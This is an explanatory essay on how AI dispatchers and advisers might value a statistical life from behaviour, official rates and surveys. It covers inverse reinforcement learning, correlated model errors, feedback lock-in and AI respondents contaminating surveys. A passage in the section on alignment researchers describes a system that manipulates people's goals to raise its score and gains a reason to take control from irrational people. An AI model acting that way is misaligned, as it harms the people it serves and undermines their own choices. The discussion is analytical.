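Computer scientists ran into the same problem with inverse reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm observes someone's behavior and infers a reward function, which scores actions and situations by how much the person wants them. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that behavior alone cannot identify the reward function of someone who makes unknown kinds of mistakes.

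They divide a person into a reward function, R, and a planner, p, which turns what the person wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Together, R and p produce a policy, π, which specifies what the person does in every situation:

p(R) = π

The observer knows π and has to work out both p and R, but many combinations produce the same π. Suppose a driver buys the sensor whenever it costs less than $20 and refuses it at any higher price. All of these explanations fit:

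| What the driver wants | How the driver decides |
|---|---|
| Safety, at $1 million per life | Makes no mistakes |
| Safety, at $11.7 million per life | Thinks the sensor removes a risk of only 1 in 585,000 |
| Nothing | Has a fixed habit of paying up to $20 |
| Danger and less money | Always picks the option that is worse by their own standards |

An AI system would buy the $60 sensor if it accepted the explanation with a VSL of $11.7 million, but not if it accepted the one with a VSL of $1 million. Watching the driver for longer would not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Without further assumptions, whatever the AI system does, its loss under some possible goal is at least half of the largest loss that any behavior could cause.

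Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits the data, as scientists often do, doesn't solve this problem. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing both the goals and the planner turns a sensible explanation into the perverse one in the last row, and adds very little to the program. The explanation with a habit and no goals is among the simplest, because it only has to describe the behavior.

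A realistic explanation of people's choices is probably longer because it has to specify the strength of each bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This is an argument, not a proof, but people have long tried and failed to find a simple rule that separates human goals from human errors.

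An algorithm therefore needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. Some are hardly controversial. If we assume that people generally prefer life to death and more money to less, we can rule out the explanation in the last row. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) gives another easy case. Competing energy suppliers sell the same product, but consumers often fail to choose the cheapest supplier when the tariffs are complicated. It is reasonable to call this a mistake, because buyers prefer to pay less for the same thing.

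Machine-learning researchers usually assume that people make random errors. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, in which the probability of choosing an option, c, depends on its expected utility:

P(c) ∝ exp(β × E[U(c)])

The parameter β represents how reliably someone picks the best option. If β is 0.05 and utility is in dollars, a driver who values the sensor at $20 will still buy it for $60 about 12 percent of the time. The parameter therefore accounts for occasional mistakes. But a driver who always underestimates the risk makes the same mistake every time, and the algorithm will wrongly estimate that the driver places little value on safety.

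Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and mental effort. Someone choosing a route at a red light will ignore information they would consider at home, so an algorithm should give more weight to choices people make after longer thought. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say this approach may avoid the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. But Armstrong and Mindermann thought it would be extremely difficult in practice and that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

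The objection about evolution is weak if the algorithm's only assumption is that thinking takes time and effort. But resource rationality does not solve every case, because a driver who has the wrong figure for the risk can think about the sensor for a week and still make the wrong decision.

Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She might want to win and think Bob's hand is weak because of the cards she has seen, or she might want to flatter Bob by losing and think his hand is strong because he seems confident. The call fits both explanations, but Alice's reasoning would distinguish them. An adviser can't inspect a driver's reasoning directly, but it can ask how large the driver thinks the risk is. This also requires assuming that people usually answer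 such questions honestly.

Any value of a statistical life (VSL) that an AI system calculates from behavior depends partly on its designers' judgments about which choices were mistakes. A company that says its dispatcher "just follows what drivers choose" should disclose those judgments, as agencies disclose the assumptions behind official values.

### Choices that people might not stand by

Lapses of self-control make it hard to decide which of a person's choices to follow. Suppose a driver decides on Sunday to use a speed limiter all week, then turns it off on Monday because they are late. The Sunday choice implies a higher VSL than the Monday one. Infante and colleagues describe a similar effect in an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, in which workers chose snacks for delivery a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to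 pick an unhealthy one, even when the delivery time was the same.

Some people would trust the driver's choice on Sunday because it was free from temptation. Bernheim and Rangel note that others would trust the later choice because they think people only appreciate a reward properly in the moment. Observing the driver's choices cannot settle this disagreement, even if an adviser offers the driver a lock that keeps the limiter on. Accepting the lock would show that the driver wanted to be held to the plan, but a driver who accepts it on Sunday is again choosing away from temptation.

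Inattention is a different problem. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of "nudging" people toward better choices, give the example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. More drivers will probably order a sensor if it comes first in an app's list of equipment. An AI system that estimated drivers' VSLs from these orders would partly be measuring the design of the app. The company could check for this by randomizing the list's order. If sales varied a lot with the order, they would be poor evidence of how much drivers value safety.

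People can refuse protection because they are poor, without making a mistake. A driver with $70 in the bank may be right to turn down a $60 sensor, and an adviser that bought it anyway could leave them unable to pay for food. But if the driver would pay $5 a month for a year, the obstacle is a shortage of cash this week rather than the total price, so the refusal is a poor guide to how a company should spend its safety budget.

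People with few options may accept risks for reasons largely unrelated to the pay offered. Suppose a driver accepts an extra 1-in-50,000 risk of death for $20. If they could freely have refused, their VSL is at most $1 million. But if refusing would have meant losing a job worth $5,000 more to them than their next-best option, then accepting was worth $5,020 to them, and their choice is consistent with any VSL up to $251 million. An AI system that ignored the threat of job loss could wrongly infer that a driver who feared unemployment cared little about danger.

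People can also adapt to bad conditions. Someone who has driven unsafe vans for twenty years may have stopped wanting protection they never expected to get. Silverman (2025), in *The Biden Administration's Initiative to Modernize Regulatory Review*, goes much further, arguing that markets and other institutions shape everyone's preferences. If so, people have no willingness to pay independent of institutions for economists to discover. Silverman concludes that the values people form through democratic discussion are at least as good a basis for policy as those they show in markets.

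This is a good reason not to treat market behavior as a neutral record of what people want. But public meetings shape preferences too, and a driver's own view may not prevail there. If an adviser could dismiss any choice as the product of bad conditions, it could overrule anyone it disagreed with. A better test would be to let drivers try a safer van for a month and then ask whether they want to keep it at the stated price.

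### Correcting choices for error

Bernheim and Rangel offer a way to use choices that conflict. They separate the options from "ancillary conditions", features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a planner does not count as relevant to the person's welfare. Examples include the order of a list and when the person decides. Option x is then unambiguously better than option y if the person never chooses y when x is available.

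For example, suppose a driver will pay at most $90 for the sensor after a safety talk, $50 at home and $15 at the end of a long shift. The driver always buys it below $15 and never above $90, so the planner should respect those choices. Between those prices, the driver's choices conflict. The driver's VSL is therefore somewhere between $750,000 and $4.5 million, and the planner has no guidance about a $60 sensor.

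Bernheim and Rangel show that such comparisons never form a cycle in which x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. When inconsistencies are small, the results are close to those of standard economics. But if a planner includes every conceivable situation, people's choices may conflict so often that they provide almost no guidance. The framework therefore lets the planner exclude some situations, such as those in which people were confused or manipulated.

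These exclusions can decide the result. If the planner ignores the driver's choice after the long shift, the range narrows to $50 to $90, and it is still unclear whether the driver should buy the $60 sensor. If the planner also excludes the choice after the safety talk as manipulated, only the choice at home remains, and the driver should not buy the sensor. Someone who thought the talk was only informative would keep that choice, and the framework shows this disagreement but does not resolve it.

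Many behavioral economists want to work out what people would have chosen without their mistakes. Hausman calls this "preference purification." Infante and colleagues object that it treats people as perfectly rational agents trapped inside faulty psychological shells. They see no good reason to think that removing the shell would uncover complete and consistent preferences.

They illustrate the problem with an experiment in which students valued coffee mugs. Students who chose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Others were given a mug first and asked what they would sell it for, and their median was $7.12. Both groups faced the same options, since everyone would leave with either a mug or money. The difference in presentation doesn't seem to justify more than doubling the mug's value, but the experiment doesn't show which value is correct. Safety may be similar.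 In Sunstein's example, someone would pay $25 to remove a risk but want $100 to accept it. That person may have no single "true" VSL between $2.5 million and $10 million.

In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), a reply to Hausman, Infante and colleagues acknowledged that he does not fully endorse the approach they were criticizing. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends a version of purification that requires only that a person's preferences be consistent, without assuming an inner rational agent. But a person could consistently value the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12, and consistency alone doesn't favor either price.

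*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* presents an impossibility result and traces the dispute to two principles: what is good for someone should not depend on how others present the options, and people's own choices should determine what is good for them. When presentation changes what people choose, as with the mugs, it is hard to uphold both.

The criticism is strongest when the person has no fact to get wrong, as with the mugs, and much weaker when someone misjudges a risk, because the adviser can correct the figure without changing the person's values. An AI adviser could therefore tell a driver that the sensor removes a 1-in-50,000 risk, but it should not decide that the driver's "real" VSL is $11.7 million and that any lower figure is an error.

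A related debate is whether satisfying preferences is good in itself or only a sign of what is good for people. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) reject the idea that welfare is getting what one prefers, since people can have false beliefs and care about things other than their own interests. They argue that preferences are still good evidence of welfare when people are pursuing their own interests and judge them reasonably well. Sarch (2015) replies that economists still have to show that this evidence is reliable enough. *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* instead defends the view that satisfying informed preferences is what makes people better off. On either view, a choice deserves more weight if the person understood the risk.

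### What alignment researchers conclude

Researchers who study AI alignment, the problem of making AI act in line with human values, have mostly concluded that observed choices are not enough. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes among systems that follow a person's instructions, intentions, preferences and values. *Position* (2024), a paper on alignment between people and AI, summarizes Gabriel's objections to relying on preferences revealed by choices. People want some things that harm them, have preferences about how others behave, and adapt their preferences to their circumstances. Developers would therefore have to filter observed preferences.

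The objection about other people's behavior applies to the fleet, where a manager might prefer that drivers take more risks to deliver faster. If a dispatcher learned from the manager's choices as well as the drivers', it could count this preference as a reason to make the drivers less safe.

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that instructions and intentions can be misinformed, irrational or unethical, and that people need to agree collectively on principles for AI. *Positive Alignment* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that presents alignment as "the fair treatment of claims." Such principles are most useful when people's interests conflict, and give less reason to overrule a driver who understands a risk and bears almost all of it.

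Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media and shopping sites, already rely heavily on observed choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that researchers often design these systems to show the items users are most likely to engage with, assuming that users find those items most rewarding. But *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that people may click a link that neither benefits them nor reflects their values. Designers of a navigation app could make the same mistake if they assumed that drivers who tap the fastest route have weighed the extra danger.

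A system that learns from choices can also change them. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. They also show that a system that tries to satisfy people's goals can gain by altering those goals. Suppose it can achieve a score of 10 on a person's original goals. It could instead manipulate the person into wanting something easier to provide, on which it can score 100, while the score on the original goals falls to 8. If it gives a 5 percent chance that the new goals are the person's real ones, the expected score from manipulation is:

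0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 8 = 12.6

The system therefore chooses manipulation, even though it estimates that this probably makes the person worse off. A navigation app could reduce this danger by estimating a driver's VSL only from choices made before it began recommending routes. Correcting people's errors carries a similar danger. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that a system whose only aim is to satisfy people's preferences has a reason to take control away from anyone who acts irrationally.

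Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the deeper mistake is to treat preferences as basic. In their view, people first evaluate their options by several standards, such as safety, cost and loyalty to colleagues, then weigh these against each other if they can, and decide. When they can't, they may neither prefer one option nor find the two equally good. If a driver can't decide between the sensor and $60, and still can't decide when the offer rises to $65, the sensor and $60 were not equally good to the driver. An adviser that demanded an answer could calculate a VSL from it, but the number would be more precise than the driver's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest representing such preferences with ranges, or with a separate score for each standard.

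One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A good adviser to one driver would explain the risk, ask what the driver wants and accept the answer. Asking is also safer than guessing from a personal profile, because profiles did not help GPT-5.4 predict individuals' choices.

A dispatcher's role is more like that of a fleet safety officer, who has duties to the drivers regardless of what bonuses they have accepted. This explains well why the same system should treat a driver's refusal differently in different jobs, but it doesn't put a dollar value on preventing a death. Two conscientious safety officers could agree about all their duties and still disagree about whether to spend $3 million to prevent one.

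## How AI could make contested numbers harder to change

Two safety officers who disagree about whether to spend $3 million can argue, and one may persuade the other. If every fleet runs an AI dispatcher with the same VSL in its instructions, nobody needs to have that argument. This saves time if the number is right, but if it is wrong or out of date, somebody still has to notice, produce better evidence and get it changed. Widespread use of AI could make each of those steps harder.

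### Old numbers in new systems

The amount people will pay for safety can change quickly. *Valuing Mortality Risk in China* (Hammitt, Geng and colleagues, 2019) compares surveys from 2005 and 2016 in Chengdu, China. Interviewers visited randomly chosen homes and asked residents whether they would pay a stated price for a painless treatment that cut their risk of dying that year by 3 or 5 in 10,000. Among people willing to pay something, the estimated VSL rose roughly 25-fold, from about $21,500 to $550,000, while median income rose less than fourfold.

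Part of the increase may come from how the surveys were done. The opening prices ran from 5 to 100 yuan in 2005 and from 300 to 5,000 yuan in 2016. People who are unsure what a treatment is worth may take the price as a hint. In the full samples, which include people who refused even a free treatment, the value rose about 20-fold. Even so, 51 percent of residents accepted an opening price of 500 yuan for the larger cut in 2016, while only 36 percent accepted 100 yuan in 2005. An agency that updated the 2005 figure in proportion to income would have reached about $78,000, a seventh of the new estimate.

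In *On the validity of the estimates of the VSL from contingent valuation*, Alberini and Ščasný (2021) gave the same questionnaire about cancer risks to two samples of Czechs five years apart. According to the OECD, the VSL rose by 41 percent between 2014 and 2019 because people had higher incomes and dreaded cancer less. The explanation about dread is puzzling, since Alberini and Ščasný find that people who dread cancer more will pay more to avoid it. But they report that income and dread together explain the whole difference between the samples. If so, an agency could anticipate some changes by tracking incomes and attitudes between full surveys.

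AI can keep an old figure in use after the agency that published it has replaced it. Developers copy a published VSL into a dispatcher's instructions or training examples. The agency later revises its figure as incomes and values change, but nobody updates the copies, because the dispatcher keeps running without any sign of a fault. For example, the US transport department used $2.5 million in 1993. A dispatcher with that figure would value the $60 collision sensor at $50 and reject it, although the department's current figure of $14.2 million makes the sensor worth $284. A language model could make the same mistake without anyone copying the number, because it learned from decades of documents that contain the older figures.

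### One mistake in many places

Suppose 100 companies each estimate their drivers' VSL, and each estimate is typically off by $4 million, in either direction. If the errors are unrelated, most of them cancel in the average. If the errors are related, fewer cancel. The typical error of the average is:

σ × √[ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n]

Here σ is the typical error of one estimate, n is the number of estimates and ρ is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical).

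| Correlation between errors | Typical error of the average of 100 estimates |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0.4 million |
| 0.25 | $2.0 million |
| 0.77 | $3.5 million |
| 1 (everyone uses the same number) | $4.0 million |

A shared number avoids the waste of using different rates at the two depots, and it doesn't make any one company's error larger on average. But when the number is too low, every company buys too little. The error is also harder to discover, because if every fleet refuses the sensor, an analyst can't compare their accidents with those of fleets that bought it, or ask drivers who have used it what they think.

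Buying AI systems from different developers restores less independence than buyers might expect, because different models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on forecasts of 568 events and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically for human forecasters. At 0.77, averaging three models' forecasts reduces the typical error by only 8 percent, compared with 42 percent if their errors were unrelated.

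Newer models have the same problem when they predict survey results. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares the accuracy of sixteen models with that of surveys of randomly chosen people. The best model's predictions were as accurate, on average, as a survey of 23 people. Together, the sixteen models were only as accurate as a survey of 25 people, but they would have matched a survey of 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

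*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that measured similarity between models depends on what the analyst counts as independent, and can almost disappear under a different baseline. Models may share some wrong answers, for instance, simply because those answers are tempting to everyone. This is a good reason not to read much into the 60 percent figure. It matters less for Bang and colleagues' result, because fifteen extra models add the equivalent of about two respondents whatever the reason for the shared errors.

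A shared tool can do harm even when it is better than what each user had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second often gets the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, it might have preferred a different candidate and hired its first choice. Under certain conditions, each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, yet together they hire weaker candidates overall than if neither had used it.

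In one of their examples the loss was about 4 percent, and under some assumptions about ranking errors there is no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) sets an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. The result also doesn't apply directly to a VSL, because two fleets can both buy the same sensor. It would apply more closely to two charities choosing road-safety projects from one list, where each project needs only one funder.

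### Evidence that repeats the official number

Economists estimate official rates from what people buy, which jobs they take and how they answer surveys. AI agents could do all three on people's behalf. Suppose shopping assistants use EPA's $11.7 million value by default. They buy the sensor whenever it costs less than $234, whatever the driver would have wanted. An economist studying the sales records sees that purchases stop at $234, multiplies that price by 50,000 and gets $11.7 million. EPA cites the study as new support for its number, and developers keep the number in their assistants. Reusens and colleagues have already calculated willingness to pay from the choices of AI travel assistants. An economist with ordinary booking records could do the same without knowing that software had made the choices.

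If people still make some of the choices, this loop only slows correction. Suppose drivers' true average VSL is $4 million and assistants make half the purchases. A study that averages all purchases gives $7.85 million. If EPA adopts that figure and the assistants use it, the next study gives about $5.9 million, so each revision halves the error. If assistants make 90 percent of purchases, each revision removes only a tenth of the remaining error, and after five revisions the number would still be about $8.5 million.

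Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a loop that can prevent correction altogether. In their model, people each measure an unknown quantity, with random errors, and tell an AI system what they believe. The system combines their beliefs and broadcasts the result. Each person treats the broadcast as independent evidence, although it already includes their own view, so they count the same evidence twice. The system then learns from these more confident beliefs, and the cycle repeats. The group never settles on the true value if:

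(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N is the number of people plus one for the AI system, λ₁ is the weight the system gives each person's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives the system's. A weight of 1 means accepting the other's stated confidence without discounting it. With 100 people, a false belief can become locked in when λ₁ and λ₂ are both just above 0.1. Below that threshold, new measurements eventually correct the group.

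Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 AI agents played people and repeatedly consulted an AI authority that summarized their views. On all four topics, the agents converged on an extreme position. Real people may be more stubborn. In more than 800,000 actual conversations with chatbots, the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time with GPT-4 but rose with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Variety also tended to fall when a new version of a model replaced an old one, but Qiu and colleagues are not certain why.

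Their work therefore shows how a false number could become fixed, but it doesn't show that this has happened. Spiro looked for a similar effect among human forecasters after the launch of ChatGPT and found none. However, the test had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Spiro estimated, and the forecasters were skilled and had little reason to copy a chatbot.

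AI-generated answers can also contaminate surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 quality checks. Estimates conflict on how often AI answers real surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as AI-generated, but about 16 percent of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Prolific, a survey company, paid for the study and supplied the detector, which outside researchers cannot test. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that 6 to 41 percent of participants failed its AI-detection tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person.

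AI answers to surveys could differ from the official number. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave six models a published survey about cleaner rivers and asked them to advise a household on how to vote. At an income of $75,000, Claude Sonnet 5 would have the household pay, on average, about four times what real people would pay, and GPT-5.6 Terra about six times. If such answers made up a tenth of a sample, they would raise its average by 30 to 50 percent. The survey was not about risks of death, but when GPT-5.4 reasoned before answering, it also overstated what people would give up for a longer life. An agency that relied on surveys containing AI answers could adopt the models' defaults as its official rate, and later models would learn that rate as a fact about people.

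Quality checks could make the contamination worse. Hammitt and colleagues got their more credible estimates by dropping respondents who gave inconsistent answers, and only 42 percent of the 2016 sample passed both of their tests. The two newest models in Alexander and Kling's study passed every test of economic logic that the researchers could score. If AI wrote 10 percent of the responses to a survey and all of them passed, while only 42 percent of the human responses did, AI would have written about 21 percent of the responses that remained.

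### One edit, many decisions

The owner of a number can easily change it even when the public can't. Suppose fleets with a million vans in total read their VSL from one government file, and an official replaces $11.7 million with $2.9 million, although nobody has published a new study or asked any drivers. Every dispatcher then values the $60 sensor at $58 and stops buying it. Once the existing sensors wear out, about 20 more people die each year.

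Officials already make changes like this without new evidence about what people value. EPA stopped putting a dollar value on deaths from air pollution in January 2026, and British ministers took the power to set NICE's threshold. But people in large organizations don't all adopt a change at once. When EPA's air office cut its VSL in 2004, the water division kept the higher figure, and the difference showed that the cut was a choice. AI systems that read the same file would all switch together. The file's owner could also be a software supplier that lowers the number to reduce its customers' costs.

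With central control, a correction reaches every system just as quickly, which solves the problem of forgotten copies. A company or government that wants to keep its systems up to date therefore has to give somebody the power to change them all.

### How much of this is due to AI

Agencies have kept old numbers for decades without AI. The newest study behind EPA's VSL appeared in 1991, and NICE did not change its threshold from 1999 until 2026. A dispatcher that checked either figure daily would have been as out of date as the agency. This is a fair reply to the worry about old numbers, but a weaker one to the worry about circular evidence. In 1999 people made their own purchases and answered their own surveys, so an agency that wanted fresh evidence could collect it.

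An explicit number is also easier to correct than one a model has learned. An engineer can search a thousand files for $11.7 million and replace it in an afternoon, but retraining a language model to change a rate it has learned may also change its behavior in other ways. The risk that a number will become hard to change is therefore a reason to store it where people can find it rather than leave it out.

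AI could make new estimates cheaper too. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) proves that, under stated assumptions, a model can eventually match the accuracy of estimates built from human data. Bang and colleagues measured how much today's models actually save. They combine a survey with a model by treating the model's prediction as extra respondents:

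combined estimate = (n × survey result + w × model's prediction) ÷ (n + w)

Here n is the number of people surveyed and w is the number of respondents the model is worth. On recent US polls the best model was worth about 31 respondents, so it made a survey of 50 people as accurate as one of 81. It would increase the effective size of a 1,000-person survey by only 3 percent. These figures are averages, and a model can do much worse on some questions. In an older set, a tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error, and nobody can tell in advance whether a question about the value of safety would be among them. Bang and colleagues advise keeping full human samples for single questions with high stakes.

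Models did best when researchers gave them a recent answer to the same question. When Claude Fable 5.2 was given poll results that were typically 12 days old, it changed them by less than one percentage point on average. Such small changes are sensible after 12 days, but a model that stayed as close to the 2005 result in Chengdu would have missed nearly all of a 25-fold rise. AI looks more useful for tasks that don't involve imitating people. For example, the OECD registered its search for studies in advance so that others could repeat it, and AI could help screen new studies every year.

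### Safeguards

The easiest safeguard is to store each rate with its source, its price year and the dates of the studies behind it. The publication date alone can mislead, as it would with EPA's 2024 guidelines. If a model helped produce the estimate, the record should also include the model's exact version. Alexander and Kling could access the two newest models only under undated names, so anyone who repeats their test may get a different model.

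An expiry date would force somebody to review the number. The OECD finds no agreed rule for when evidence is too old to use, and reviewers often go back 10 to 20 years but seldom explain why. Ten years would have been far too long in Chengdu, so a review could fall due whenever average income has risen by, say, 20 percent. The designers also have to decide what happens if nobody reviews the number. If it disappears, the dispatcher will use an unstated default. It would be safer to keep the old number, mark it as expired and have a person approve any purchase that depends on it.

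Published ranges for the value of a life show which purchases depend on the exact figure. The sensor, at $3 million per death prevented, is worth buying at any value in HHS's range of $6.6 million to $21.5 million, so a dispatcher could buy it automatically. The dispatcher would refer a measure to a manager if its cost per death prevented fell inside the range. This limits the damage from a moderate error in the central figure, but the whole range can be wrong if the studies behind it share a bias.

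Surveying only humans is the most direct protection against circular evidence, but it is hard to guarantee online. Pew Research Center picks US home addresses at random and first contacts people by mail, so an AI agent cannot sign itself up, but a real person can still paste the questions into a chatbot. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that telling respondents not to use AI had less effect than other measures, and it also recommends tracking keystrokes. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) found that existing text detectors do little better than chance against AI agents that imitate a whole person, although clues in the agents' behavior help. Interviews in people's homes, like those in Chengdu, avoid most of these problems. They cost much more, but an agency that needs a new VSL only once every few years can probably afford them.

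Survey methods can't protect the data on purchases and jobs. Sellers and employers would have to record whether a person or an AI agent made each choice, so economists could separate the two. A fleet could also let a random group of drivers choose their safety equipment each year without a recommendation, which would keep some evidence independent of the official number.

None of these measures stops an official from editing the number. A public log could require a reason and evidence for every change, and a delay of a few weeks before AI systems adopt the new number would give critics time to object. The delay would also hold up good corrections, but that matters little when agencies seldom revise the number more than once a year.

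## Ways to decide when official rates and behaviour conflict

Even when both are up to date, an official rate and the rate implied by people's choices can lead to different decisions. The dispatcher has a value of life of $11.7 million in one file and $1 million in another, and must either buy the $60 sensor or refuse it. Checking whether both values lead to the same decision should come before arguing about which one is right.

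### Checking whether the disagreement matters

A break-even test shows whether the conflict between the two rates affects a purchase. The company compares both rates with the purchase's cost per death prevented. If both are above that cost or both are below it, the company doesn't need to choose between them. For example, a reflective-vest program that costs $500,000 per death prevented is worth buying at either rate, and a redesigned cab that costs $15 million per death prevented isn't worth buying at either. The sensor costs $3 million per death prevented, which is between the two rates, so whether it is worth buying depends on which rate the company uses.

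For the sensor to be worth buying, the official rate needs at least 19 percent of the weight. If w is its weight and the drivers' rate gets the rest, the sensor breaks even when:

11.7w + 1 × (1 − w) = 3

w = 2 ÷ 10.7 ≈ 0.19

A manager would refuse the purchase only if they put more than 81 percent of the weight on the figure that comes from icy-route bonuses and skipped safety features. Managers who would give that figure 30 percent and 70 percent can therefore both support the purchase without agreeing on the weight.

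The test assumes that the engineers' estimate of the risk is correct. If the sensor removes a risk of only 1 in 100,000, it costs $6 million per death prevented, and the official rate needs 47 percent of the weight. Checking crash data may then be a better use of time than arguing about the value of a life.

Now suppose the sensor protects pedestrians instead of drivers. The $1 million figure no longer applies, because it measures what drivers would pay for their own safety, and a driver who takes a $20 bonus cannot accept a risk on a pedestrian's behalf. The company has no record of what these pedestrians would pay, so the official average is the best estimate available. At that rate, the sensor is worth $234.

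A real sensor would probably protect both groups. If s is the share of the lives saved that belong to pedestrians, the sensor is worth:

$234 × s + $20 × (1 − s)

This reaches $60 when s is about 19 percent. The number is the same as before because the arithmetic is the same, but the company can estimate s from crash reports, whereas it had to choose w by judgment. If a quarter of the lives saved belong to pedestrians, the sensor is worth $73.50, and the company should buy the sensor even if it accepts the drivers' rate in full.

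### Who bears the risk, who pays and who has agreed

The pedestrian case suggests a way to choose a rate before doing any arithmetic, by asking whose life is at risk, whose money is at stake and who has agreed to the trade.

| Situation | Where to start | When to depart from it |
|---|---|---|
| People pay to reduce a risk to themselves | Their own informed choice | The choice also endangers others, or they don't understand the risk |
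| A company exposes other people to a risk | The official rate, as a minimum | Those people want more protection |
| A public body spends public money | The rate that the government has set for that budget | The law or elected officials require something else |

An AI system that advises one driver should explain the risk, ask what reducing it is worth to the driver, and accept the answer. It should mention the official rate only after the driver answers, so that the figure doesn't influence the answer. It should also say how much of the benefit goes to other people on the road.

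For the dispatcher, the answer depends on who pays. If the $60 comes out of drivers' wages, they should have a say. If the company pays, the drivers' low rate is a poor reason to refuse them the sensor, because they don't get the $60 instead. The company could test its argument by offering each driver either the sensor or $60 in cash, which would cost it the same. If it would not make that offer, it is using the drivers' preferences to save its own money.

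A system working for a ministry should follow the official guidance, even when it gives no dollar value for preventing a death. The EPA, for example, decided to stop putting a dollar value on deaths from air pollution. The system can comply and still report how many deaths a rule would prevent and the cost per death prevented. Officials and the public can then compare that cost with any rate they choose.

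This sorting fails when people disagree about whether anyone consented. A company has an interest in saying its drivers accepted a risk. A useful check is whether a driver could refuse the icy route and lose only the bonus.

Sorting also leaves open which official rate to use, because governments have several. *Two numbers, one decision* (2026), an article from the Office of Health Economics (OHE), applies the distinction between two kinds of health threshold to climate spending. What people would pay matters when setting a budget, while what the money would otherwise buy matters when dividing it up. According to OHE, values based on the value of a statistical life are typically about ten times those that health bodies use to divide fixed budgets.

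Suppose the dispatcher has only $3 million to spend this year, enough for either the sensors, which prevent one death, or better tires, which prevent two. Both are easily worth buying at the official rate of $11.7 million per death prevented, but one more person would die if it bought the sensors instead of the tires. The dispatcher should buy the tires, then use the official rate to argue for another $3 million.

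OHE also suggests a reporting standard under which analysts would state what kind of decision they face and how other values would change the conclusion. In one of its examples, researchers valued the deaths caused by London's summer heat island, the extra warmth of a built-up area, at £453 million with a value per life year and at £987 million with a VSL. A reader who saw only one of these totals would not know that the choice of method could more than double the estimate.

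### Combining the two as evidence

If the question is what a particular driver would pay once informed, the official average and the driver's record are both evidence, and an AI system can weight each by its reliability. The standard formula for the weight on the average is:

weight = e² ÷ (e² + s²)

Here e is the typical error in the estimate for this driver, and s is how much people's true values typically differ from the average. Suppose s is $6 million and the driver's record implies a VSL of $1 million. The result depends on how good the record is:

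| Typical error in the driver's estimate | Weight on the official average | Combined VSL | Value of the $60 sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million (a few bonuses) | 50% | $6.35 million | $127 |
| $3 million (many purchases) | 20% | $3.14 million | $63 |
| $2 million (careful answers to clear questions) | 10% | $2.07 million | $41 |

The adviser should recommend the sensor if its evidence about the person is poor, and recommend keeping the money if that evidence is good. This is a sensible way to use an official rate as a default, because the rate has less influence as the adviser learns more about the person.

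An analyst could easily misapply this method by setting s to the uncertainty in the average instead of the differences between people. The OECD's average for the United States has a standard error of about $0.9 million. With that figure as s, the official rate would get 92 percent of the weight even in the second row, and the system would treat nearly everyone as average because researchers had measured the average precisely.

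The arithmetic also assumes that estimates are off by a fixed amount, such as $3 million in either direction. If they are off by a factor, such as three times too high or too low, averaging their logarithms makes more sense. The combined figure then reaches $3 million only when the official rate has about 45 percent of the weight, instead of 19 percent. VSL estimates vary so much that assuming they are off by a factor is often more realistic, so an analyst should try both methods.

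No weighting can correct a mistake that affects the whole record, such as a driver always underestimating the danger. The adviser would have to correct the driver's belief and ask again.

### When the doubt is about what is right

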